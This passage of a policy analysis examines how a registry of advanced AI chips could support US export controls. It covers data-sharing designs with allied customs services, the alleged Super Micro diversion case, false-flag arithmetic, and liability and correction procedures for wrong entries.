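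American lawyers think the rule may go beyond what the statute allows. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS used to advise that its rules didn't cover renting out computing power, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. BIS had also supported a bill to give it authority over remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. It now seems to claim that authority over services that foreign companies provide from abroad.

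BIS also says some of this renting has been illegal since 2023. According to Holland & Knight, the preamble applies the older rule to chips whose main or only remote user was a Chinese company, and advises companies in breach to report themselves. A Malaysian operator that rented out its hall in 2024, believing this was legal, would take a risk by giving its own government a full history that BIS might later see. Allies could reasonably demand that BIS promise to use shared entries to find missing chips and not to punish old rentals.

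The other worry is commercial. The US Commerce Department enforces export controls, but it also has a large staff that helps American companies sell abroad, and the neocloud competes with Amazon and Microsoft. Thailand would ask who else in the department could see the neocloud's stock of chips. It might be just as unhappy about Malaysia seeing it, because the two countries compete for the same data centre investment.

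On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called serious security problems in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and asked Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a "backdoor", a hidden way in. Nvidia denied that it did. The suspicion was easier to sustain once the press reported that American authorities had hidden trackers in some shipments of AI chips. The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) repeats that report. No one has shown that Nvidia builds trackers into its chips, but a foreign buyer may not care whether a tracker is in the shipment or in the chip.

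China is the largest trading partner of each of the five countries in the November rule, and it could ask them the questions it asked Nvidia. A government could more easily explain sharing records of sales and serial numbers than letting Washington locate chips on its territory by signal. It would still have to explain why it was sending Washington the names of Chinese-owned data centres.

### Why Washington hesitates

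The governments that most need the data are often the ones BIS trusts least. It put the five countries on its list because chips go missing there. A smuggler with a friend in a ministry would quickly learn that an entry had been marked as suspect. A partner government might also be honest but slow, or might decline to prosecute a large employer.

Sharing the registry with more governments also gives spies more ways to reach it. Suppose ten governments can search it, and each has an independent 3% chance per year that a foreign intelligence service steals a password or recruits an official. The chance of at least one breach in a year is 1 − 0.97¹⁰, or about 26%. The 3% is only an illustration, but the risk grows with each government added, and the registry designs differ in how much each breach would expose.

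### Twenty servers at Port Klang

Suppose that in December 2027 the small rental company sells 20 of its 125 servers, containing 160 chips, to a trader. The servers arrive at Port Klang, Malaysia's largest port, in a crate labelled as used office computers bound for Hong Kong. A Malaysian customs officer opens the crate. Malaysia's permit rule covers goods in transit, so she can hold the crate if she recognises what is inside.

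| Design | What Malaysia learns | What it gives back | Who can cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case-by-case requests | Whatever BIS decides to tell it about the 20 servers | The facts of the case | BIS, by not replying |
| Hit/no-hit queries | Whether the servers may be in Malaysia or Hong Kong | The query, which shows BIS where the servers are | The custodian, by closing the accounts |
| Linked national registries | That no other registry has announced the servers | Confirmations of arrivals; its own records on request | Either country, for its own link |
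| One joint registry | The full history, and perhaps the other 980 servers | Every entry on its territory | Whoever hosts the registry |

With case-by-case requests, the officer's ministry sends the serial numbers to BIS, which finds them in the licence file or in the server builder's records. This would probably be slower than a routine gun trace, because each request has to pass through two governments. BIS controls what the answer says, so it can protect an investigation. The method is available now, but it relies on an officer who is already suspicious and can hold the crate until the reply comes.

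Hit/no-hit queries would give her an answer while the crate is still open. She would enter the serial numbers with "Malaysia", then with "Hong Kong", and get "no match" both times. European police have searched one another's fingerprint and DNA files this way since the 2000s under the Prüm system, requesting the name separately after a match. The United States has similar fingerprint agreements with countries whose citizens can visit without a visa.

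Malaysia would learn almost nothing about the Thai neocloud from its query, while BIS would learn that servers licensed for Thailand had turned up at Port Klang. A fair version would also let BIS query Malaysian records, with Malaysian officials having a say in which ones. The daily limits on lookups would have to cover customs services too, in case an officer worked for a smuggler.

Linked registries would require each government to list the chips on its own soil. When chips cross a border, the registry they leave sends a notice and the registry they enter confirms their arrival. In March 2027 the American registry would announce 8,000 chips and the Thai registry would confirm them. When the 20 servers reached Port Klang, the officer would see at once that Thailand had sent no notice. Even if she never opened the crate, Thailand's list would still show the chips, and the next honest count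 there would find them missing.

European countries already consult one another's vehicle registers in this way through EUCARIS, a network with no central database of cars. The design suits localisation laws because each country's entries stay within its borders, and a thief who broke into one registry would get only that country's records. Its weakness is that smugglers would send chips through whichever country had the worst registry or none. Malaysia may soon have the beginnings of a registry, but the other governments in the chain would each have to build their own.

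A joint registry would catch the most problems, because an analyst could see the same serial number under two owners or add up the 500 chips in Thailand and the 400 in Malaysia. It would also require the most from allies. Since Commerce does not have to record chips inside the United States, Thailand might list every accelerator it has in a registry that included none of America's. If Commerce hosted the registry, Washington could shut Thailand out during a trade dispute. A treaty custodian would move that power to a council, where Thailand might not have a vote.

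A government that shares a database with allies risks having a partner mishandle the data, and the partner risks losing access after coming to depend on it. Both happened with the Schengen Information System, Europe's shared database of wanted people and stolen goods. A confidential EU evaluation, leaked in 2018, found that Britain had made unauthorised copies of the database. Britain remained in the system until its transition out of the EU ended at the end of 2020, when its police lost a tool they used every day and had to fall back on slower channels.

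For the five countries, hit/no-hit queries look like the best place to start. They would give customs officers the one fact they lack, they would expose very little if a partner leaked, and Commerce could offer them as soon as it had a record that included serial numbers. Linking registries makes sense later, with governments that have built a useful one of their own. I would limit a joint registry to a few close allies that already share intelligence.

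### Chips in return for help

BIS already ties access to chips to cooperation on export controls. According to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*, officials reviewing licences for the five countries will consider how effective each country's export controls are and how well it coordinates with BIS on enforcement. Under the rule, countries that tolerate evasion also risk import restrictions, tighter licensing or a lower status in the American system. In July 2026, by contrast, BIS raised the United Arab Emirates' status and approved its government and certain companies to receive advanced chips without a licence, citing the country's commitment to preventing diversion and its military partnership with the United States.

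Allied governments should have access to the registry in return for the enforcement work that only a host government can do, such as having customs officers open crates. Supplying the chips is probably enough to secure cooperation from a government that badly wants data centres and has no other supplier, but it gives customs officers little reason to carry out inspections. If they send reports to Washington and never find out whether a tip was right, they will soon have other priorities, and a minister who has to defend the arrangement in parliament will have no results to cite.

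Washington might not have to give Thailand much in return for Thai companies' registry entries. Thailand can question the neocloud itself, so it would probably care more about the American cloud companies that the November rule exempts from licensing. Sellers will report those shipments to BIS every month, but the published summary of the rule doesn't provide for Thailand to get a copy. The number of American-owned chips in Thailand is therefore an obvious thing for Washington to offer, though American cloud companies would be the first to object.

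## Who is responsible when an entry is wrong?

Every large register contains mistakes, so a customs officer at Port Klang who gets "no match" for a crate of servers may hold up a lawful shipment. How the entry went wrong determines who made the mistake, who has to fix it and who pays for the delay.

### Six ways to be wrong

| Error | How it could happen on the 8,000-chip order | Who gets hurt |
|---|---|---|
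| Mistyped identity | The distributor's clerk swaps two digits in a server's serial number | The neocloud, which seems to have lost a server; whoever owns the server with the other number |
| Unrecorded transfer | The neocloud sells 125 servers and nobody files the sale | The next honest buyer; the neocloud too, if the sale was lawful and a clerk forgot |
| False report of diversion | A network fault makes 1,000 chips look missing | The neocloud, its lenders and its customers |
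| Missed diversion | The chips go to China and the record still puts them near Bangkok | US policy; honest neoclouds, if Washington tightens the rules for the whole country |
| Forged evidence | An inspector counts fake servers and signs the form | The same people, and the inspector's reputation |
| System failure | A software update loses a day of filings | Anyone who needed an answer that day |

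Suppose a false report delays the neocloud's application for 4,000 more chips, which it could rent out at $2 an hour each. Each day of delay would cost it $192,000 in sales, and a month would cost nearly $6 million.

Missed diversions undermine a registry more than false accusations do, but no company can put a figure on what it loses from one. The custodian will therefore get many complaints from companies it has wrongly accused and almost none about chips it has wrongly cleared. If it learns only from complaints, it will gradually become more lenient, so it also has to inspect some entries that nobody has complained about.

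Typing errors are easy to prevent. In the International Registry of Mobile Assets, the aircraft registry in Dublin, one wrong digit in a serial number can leave a claim attached to an engine that doesn't exist. A chip registry could ask designers to upload every serial number they have issued, then reject any filing whose number isn't on the list. Random numbering would also help, since a mistyped number would almost never match another real chip.

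Unrecorded transfers are harder because the old entry still looks correct. Corporate Jet Investor's *The road to Cape Town was paved with good intentions* says that registrations in the aircraft registry never lapse, which causes many problems. A chip entry could change to "unconfirmed" if nobody has confirmed it for six months. This would help a customs officer judge how far to trust the entry, without implying that anyone had done something wrong.

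### The warehouse with thousands of fake servers

The Super Micro case suggests how a record can pass several checks and still be false. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server builder, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker. The Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* alleges that a Southeast Asian firm, called Company-1 in the indictment, bought about $2.5 billion of servers in 2024 and 2025 and named itself as the end user. A logistics company then allegedly repacked servers in unmarked boxes and sent them to China, including about $510 million worth in roughly three weeks of spring 2025. At $50,000 a chip, that would be around 10,000 chips, more than the whole Bangkok order.

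The manufacturer's compliance staff became suspicious, put holds on shipments and started audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026). The indictment alleges that Liaw and Chang got the holds removed, and that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases to make it look as if Company-1 had enough data-centre space for everything it was buying. For an audit in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a rented warehouse with non-working replica servers, of which they had thousands.

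Some of the same dummies reappeared in December 2025, when the Commerce Department sent an officer to check. Prosecutors say Sun and another broker loosened labels and serial-number stickers with a hair dryer and moved them onto the replicas and their boxes. The warehouse's surveillance cameras filmed them doing it. Avellar and Grunewald write that one defendant posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during the inspection.

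Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracy to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a judge will sentence him in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and Chang has not appeared in court, so most of this is still allegation. Super Micro is not a defendant and says its current senior leaders didn't know about the scheme.

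A registry in 2025 would probably have listed Company-1's servers at that warehouse, with an order, a lease, an audit report and matching serial numbers to support the entry. But prosecutors say the defendants and their friends supplied or arranged all four, so their agreement would have proved little. Better evidence would have come from another source, such as the warehouse's power bill or the chips' own cryptographic keys.

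An inspector who mistakes convincing dummies for real chips has made a false entry, though it would be harsh to blame her alone. The registry can protect her, and everyone who relies on her entries, by recording how she checked. For example, an entry should say whether she read the stickers on 20 boxed servers or switched on 20 servers and confirmed their keys, instead of just "verified".

### Why half the alarms could be false

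Even when no one falsifies the evidence, a registry produces many false accusations if diversion is rare. Consider a hypothetical registry of 1,000,000 chips, of which smugglers have diverted 1%. If the system catches 90% of the diverted chips and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it flags 9,000 diverted chips and 9,900 that were not diverted.

- Diverted chips: 10,000, of which the system flags 9,000 and misses 1,000.
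- Honest chips: 990,000, of which it wrongly flags 9,900.

It raises 18,900 flags and only 9,000 are right, which is 48%. A coin would do slightly better at telling which flags to believe. In symbols, if d is the share of chips diverted, s the share of diverted chips caught and f the share of honest chips wrongly flagged, then

share of flags that are right = d × s / (d × s + (1 − d) × f)

The result depends heavily on d, the share of chips diverted, which nobody knows. If smugglers had diverted 0.1% of the chips, about 8% of the same system's flags would be correct. With 1% diverted, the custodian would have to cut the false-flag rate from 1% to about 0.1% for nine in ten flags to be correct.

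An automatic penalty for each flag would therefore fall more often on legitimate chips than on diverted ones. An honest neocloud with 8,000 chips would get about 80 false flags at each check, and its chance of getting none is practically zero. If BIS suspended the licence of any company with a flag, it would have to suspend the licence of every large operator.

Counting flags by company works much better. If the neocloud has sold 1,000 of its chips, the system flags about 900 of those and 70 of the remaining 7,000, for a total of 970 instead of the 80 expected if it had sold none. Chance alone would change the 80 by only about nine. A single missing server would add seven flags, which nobody could distinguish from chance variation.

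A second check also helps. If an inspector applied another test with the same error rates to the 18,900 flagged chips, 8,100 diverted and 99 honest ones would fail again, and 99% of the remaining flags would be right. However, the second test would miss 900 more diverted chips. These figures hold only if the two tests fail for unrelated reasons, and often they won't. A broken network link in Bangkok would make all 8,000 chips fail a location check both times. The second test should therefore be of a different kind, preferably a person looking in the racks.

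A flag is therefore a good reason to send an inspector, but not to fine anyone. Avellar and Grunewald similarly say their proposals are designed to detect possible violations, not to enforce the rules by themselves.

### What sellers answer for

American sellers already carry some liability for bad information. Their liability for what a reseller does later depends on their "knowledge", which the export rules define broadly. Being aware that something is very probable counts, and officials may infer knowledge if a seller deliberately avoids the facts. A seller who sees no red flags may generally believe what the customer says. Red flags include a buyer whose business has no use for the product, a freight company as the final address, and a customer who turns down free installation.

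"Self-blinding" means deliberately avoiding information, for example by telling the sales team never to ask where the servers will go. A registry would make this harder to excuse, because a prosecutor would ask why the distributor skipped a ten-second lookup of the neocloud. But the distributor would also have to deal with the registry's mistakes, since a false report is a red flag too. If a network fault made the registry wrongly report 1,000 chips missing, a cautious distributor would cancel the sale and the neocloud would lose its supplier.

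The US Commerce Department can impose civil penalties for an export violation without proving that the company knew about it, though criminal penalties require wilfulness. FedEx paid $500,000 to settle 53 alleged violations over aircraft parts it carried to two blacklisted organisations, one in France and one in Pakistan. According to *Federal Express Corporation v. United States Department of Commerce* (2022), Commerce had alleged that FedEx's screening software flagged a recipient only if its name exactly matched the full name on the blacklist, even when the address was nearly identical. FedEx then sued, arguing that it couldn't be liable for aiding a violation it didn't know about, but the federal appeals court in Washington ruled against it.

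A distributor that shipped chips to a smuggler because a registry entry was wrong could face a civil penalty, but Commerce's guidelines make that unlikely. According to the guidelines, many violations come from good-faith misreadings or carelessness, and the bureau can often close a case with a warning letter or no action if there are no aggravating factors.

Export law forbids false statements to BIS and requires a company to tell BIS if an important fact in an earlier statement changes. The House Rules Committee's June text would enforce the chip rules under the same law. If Commerce required the neocloud to report its stock, the neocloud would probably commit an offence by leaving "8,000" in the record after selling 1,000 chips, even if the number was true when filed.

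If the chipmaker held the registry, contracts would settle most disputes, and they favour the chipmaker. Software terms usually disclaim any promise of accuracy and cap damages at what the customer paid. Nvidia gives Fleet Intelligence away, so such a cap would be zero. If Nvidia wrongly decided that the neocloud had diverted chips and stopped selling to it, the neocloud would have little to sue over, because a company may normally choose its customers. A buyer who needs next year's chips will also hesitate to sue the only company that supplies them.

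### Suing the Commerce Department

A court would be even less help if Commerce held the record. Section 1762 of the Export Control Reform Act usually stops companies from using the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets a judge overturn a decision that is arbitrary or has no evidence behind it. The June amendment would extend Section 1762 to the chip record.

Besides covering lawsuits, the exemption means Commerce doesn't have to hold formal hearings or publish draft rules for comment, although the June amendment separately orders it to consult the public. An earlier export law had the same exemption, and in 1991 ACUS, the federal body that studies how agencies work, concluded that it made licensing decisions final and unreviewable.

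Section 1762 has an exception for civil penalties, which Commerce can impose only after notice and the chance of a hearing. The neocloud could therefore have a hearing if Commerce fined it $10,000 over a wrong entry. But if an official refused a licence for 4,000 chips worth $200 million because of the same entry, the applicant could appeal to the head of BIS, and nobody outside the department would have to look at the evidence.

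The remaining route to court is a claim that the agency acted *ultra vires*, or beyond its legal powers. It can succeed only if the law does not rule out all court review, the company has no other way to get a review, and the agency plainly broke a clear and mandatory prohibition in the statute. Such claims rarely succeed, and courts have compared them to a Hail Mary pass. Most wrong entries would be ordinary mistakes of fact, which would not meet this test.

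Commerce put a Chinese textile company on the Entity List in 2020 for using forced labour. The company denied the finding and petitioned the department, but it was still listed two years later, when the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the listing in *Changji Esquel Textile Co. Ltd. v. Raimondo* (2022). The court considered whether the law let Commerce list companies over human rights, and did not decide whether this company had used forced labour.

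The judges also doubted that an agency's breach of its own regulations could ever support an *ultra vires* claim. So if Commerce promised in a regulation to correct registry errors within 30 days and then took a year, a company could probably do nothing about it. The company would at least have an argument if Congress had written the deadline into the statute as a clear command, but the June amendment contains no such deadline.

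Moloney (2025) wants to protect BIS's authority but finds that Entity List decisions often lack transparency and involve long delays. *Contrary to National Security* reports that companies have struggled to challenge their listings, despite some compelling arguments. If a case did reach a judge, BIS's appeal rules allow the government to submit classified evidence that the other side never sees. A registry entry based on a tip from an intelligence agency would be almost impossible to dispute.

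Compensation is a separate problem, because a government can be sued only where it has agreed to be. The Federal Tort Claims Act lets people claim for the negligence of federal employees, but it excludes claims based on misrepresentation and claims that arise abroad, where the Thai neocloud would suffer its loss. In 1961 the Supreme Court applied the misrepresentation exclusion to reject a claim by a couple who had bought a house in reliance on a careless federal appraisal and later found its walls cracking. An American university that bought stolen servers after a Commerce lookup service wrongly returned "match" would be in much the same position.

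### Immunity, and Article 28

A treaty body would usually be immune from national courts as well. Governments give international organisations this protection so that no one member can control them through its courts. But in 2019 the US Supreme Court held that the International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank, had only the immunity that foreign governments have, which doesn't cover commercial activity. Keeping a register of strategic goods, however, looks more like regulation than commerce, and the treaty could explicitly grant wider immunity.

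The Cape Town Convention treats the aircraft registry's supervisor and its operator differently. ICAO, which supervises the registry, can have immunity, while Aviareto, which runs it, is liable under Article 28 for losses that result directly from an error or omission by its staff or from a system malfunction. Claims go to the courts of Ireland, where Aviareto has its headquarters. If Aviareto's software dropped an entry and a search wrongly showed no claim on an aircraft, a person who lost money by relying on that search could sue a company able to pay.

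The text in South Africa's *Convention on International Interests in Mobile Equipment Act* (2007) limits the registrar's liability. The registrar isn't liable for false information that it recorded or passed on exactly as received, or for a malfunction that the best current practice, including back-ups and security, could not have prevented. A court may also reduce the compensation if the claimant helped to cause the loss.

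On the Bangkok order, those terms would cover a serial number that the custodian's clerk mistyped and a day of filings lost in an update. They would not cover a serial number that the distributor mistyped, the unrecorded October sale or a set of moved stickers. The university that relied on a wrong "match" to buy ten servers could recover its money if the custodian's software was at fault, though perhaps not all of it, because it could have tested the chips' keys before paying.

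Article 28 also requires the registrar to hold insurance or a financial guarantee at a level that ICAO determines. The aircraft protocol sets a minimum for each event, equal to the highest value of an aircraft object. That works because a bad entry usually concerns one aircraft or engine. The comparable unit for chips is a whole data hall, worth $400 million in the Bangkok example, and one bad update could affect a hundred halls at once. A chip custodian would probably need a cap on each event as well. It could still buy the cover at an affordable price, because it wouldn't be insuring against false information that others submit.

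If Congress allowed it, Commerce could offer something similar by setting up a small fund to pay for its own clerical errors. A chipmaker could accept the same terms by contract, and BIS could require them before relying on the chipmaker's data.

### Getting an entry corrected

A quick correction helps most companies more than the right to sue. American credit reports are a useful precedent because they also record what third parties say about people who never asked to be on file. In 2013 the Federal Trade Commission reported that one in five consumers had found an error that a credit bureau corrected after a complaint. By law, a bureau has 30 days in most cases to investigate a dispute and must delete whatever it can't verify.

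Deleting whatever the custodian can't verify would be a gift to smugglers, who would dispute every true flag and wait for the deadline. But chips have an advantage over debts, which is that an honest owner can produce them. Suppose, as in the first section, that a clerk has recorded the wrong building for one of the neocloud's servers and eight chips seem to be missing. The procedure could run like this:

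1. *Notice.* The custodian tells the neocloud within two working days which chips it has flagged and why. If investigators have set a silent flag, the two days start when it expires.
2. *Provisional status.* The entry reads "disputed" to anyone who looks it up. BIS may hold back eight chips from the next licence, but not all 4,000.
3. *Dispute.* The neocloud has ten working days to show the server, by switching it on for a remote identity check or by letting an auditor in.
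4. *Decision.* The custodian has ten more working days to check what the neocloud has shown. If it misses that deadline the flag drops. If the neocloud has shown nothing, the flag stays.
5. *Appeal.* Somebody who didn't make the first decision hears any appeal, with a deadline of their own.
6. *Repair.* The custodian adds the right building with a date and keeps the old entry visible to investigators. It also tells everyone who looked up the server while the entry was wrong.

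The June amendment covers only a small part of this. If Commerce decides to make companies report failed checks, its rule must take into account a "reasonable time" for them to verify or repair the mechanism before reporting. That could give a company time to repair a chip that has dropped off the network before it faces an accusation.

Commerce could also send appeals to its administrative law judges, who preside over hearings inside the agency. Section 1762 lets the Secretary appoint these judges and limits them to Commerce's own cases. They would be faster than a court and more detached than the official who raised the flag. If Nvidia held the registry, appeals should go to an outsider, because Nvidia might want to keep or drop the customer it was ruling on. Users of the aircraft registry can complain without suing, because ICAO's regulations for it cover complaints and liability in separate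 sections.

### Would bigger fines make the record more accurate?

Heavy penalties could easily make a registry less accurate, because they give companies a reason to hide their errors. Suppose the neocloud finds that it forgot to record the sale of 20 chips. The fine for a wrong entry is $300,000, and the chance that anyone else will notice is 10%. If it owns up, it pays $300,000. If it keeps quiet, it pays $30,000 on average. Doubling the fine doubles both amounts, so keeping quiet is still cheaper. At these odds, owning up is cheaper only if the fine for a company that corrects itself is less than a tenth of the fine for one that gets caught. More frequent inspections would allow a smaller discount. BIS already treats companies that disclose their own violations more leniently, but a registry would need a much steeper discount, and there should probably be no fine for small errors that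 a company corrects quickly.

Credit reporting supports the same conclusion. American lenders supply data to the bureaus voluntarily, and a consumer generally can't sue a lender just for sending in a wrong figure, but can sue if the lender fails to investigate after a dispute. As a result, lenders go unpunished for many wrong figures, but they keep reporting. A chip registry could make reporting mandatory, so companies would be less likely to drop out altogether, at least in the United States. But a Thai reseller facing large fines for honest mistakes might report as little as it could.

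Penalties for failing to report suspicions encourage over-reporting. American banks risk large fines if they miss signs of money laundering, and the law protects them from lawsuits by customers they report by mistake. They now file more than four million suspicious activity reports a year, far more than investigators can follow up. If server builders faced the same fines and had the same legal protection, BIS would get a report on every customer with a delayed shipment, and well under half of the reports would be correct.

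People who report honest suspicions, including employees, still need protection. If the indictment is accurate, the Super Micro staff who put holds on Company-1's orders were right, and their own executives undid the holds. The protection should require good faith. Otherwise, a rival could report the neocloud near Bangkok every time that company applied for a licence.

Aviation has already tested a version of this. American pilots who report their own inadvertent mistakes within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension, provided there was no crime or accident. The Federal Aviation Administration, which punishes pilots, ran the scheme at first, and pilots didn't trust it. NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over in 1976 and removes names before passing reports on. A neocloud clerk who finds 20 unrecorded chips might be just as reluctant to tell BIS, and more willing to tell an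 auditor or a separate office that could correct the entry first.
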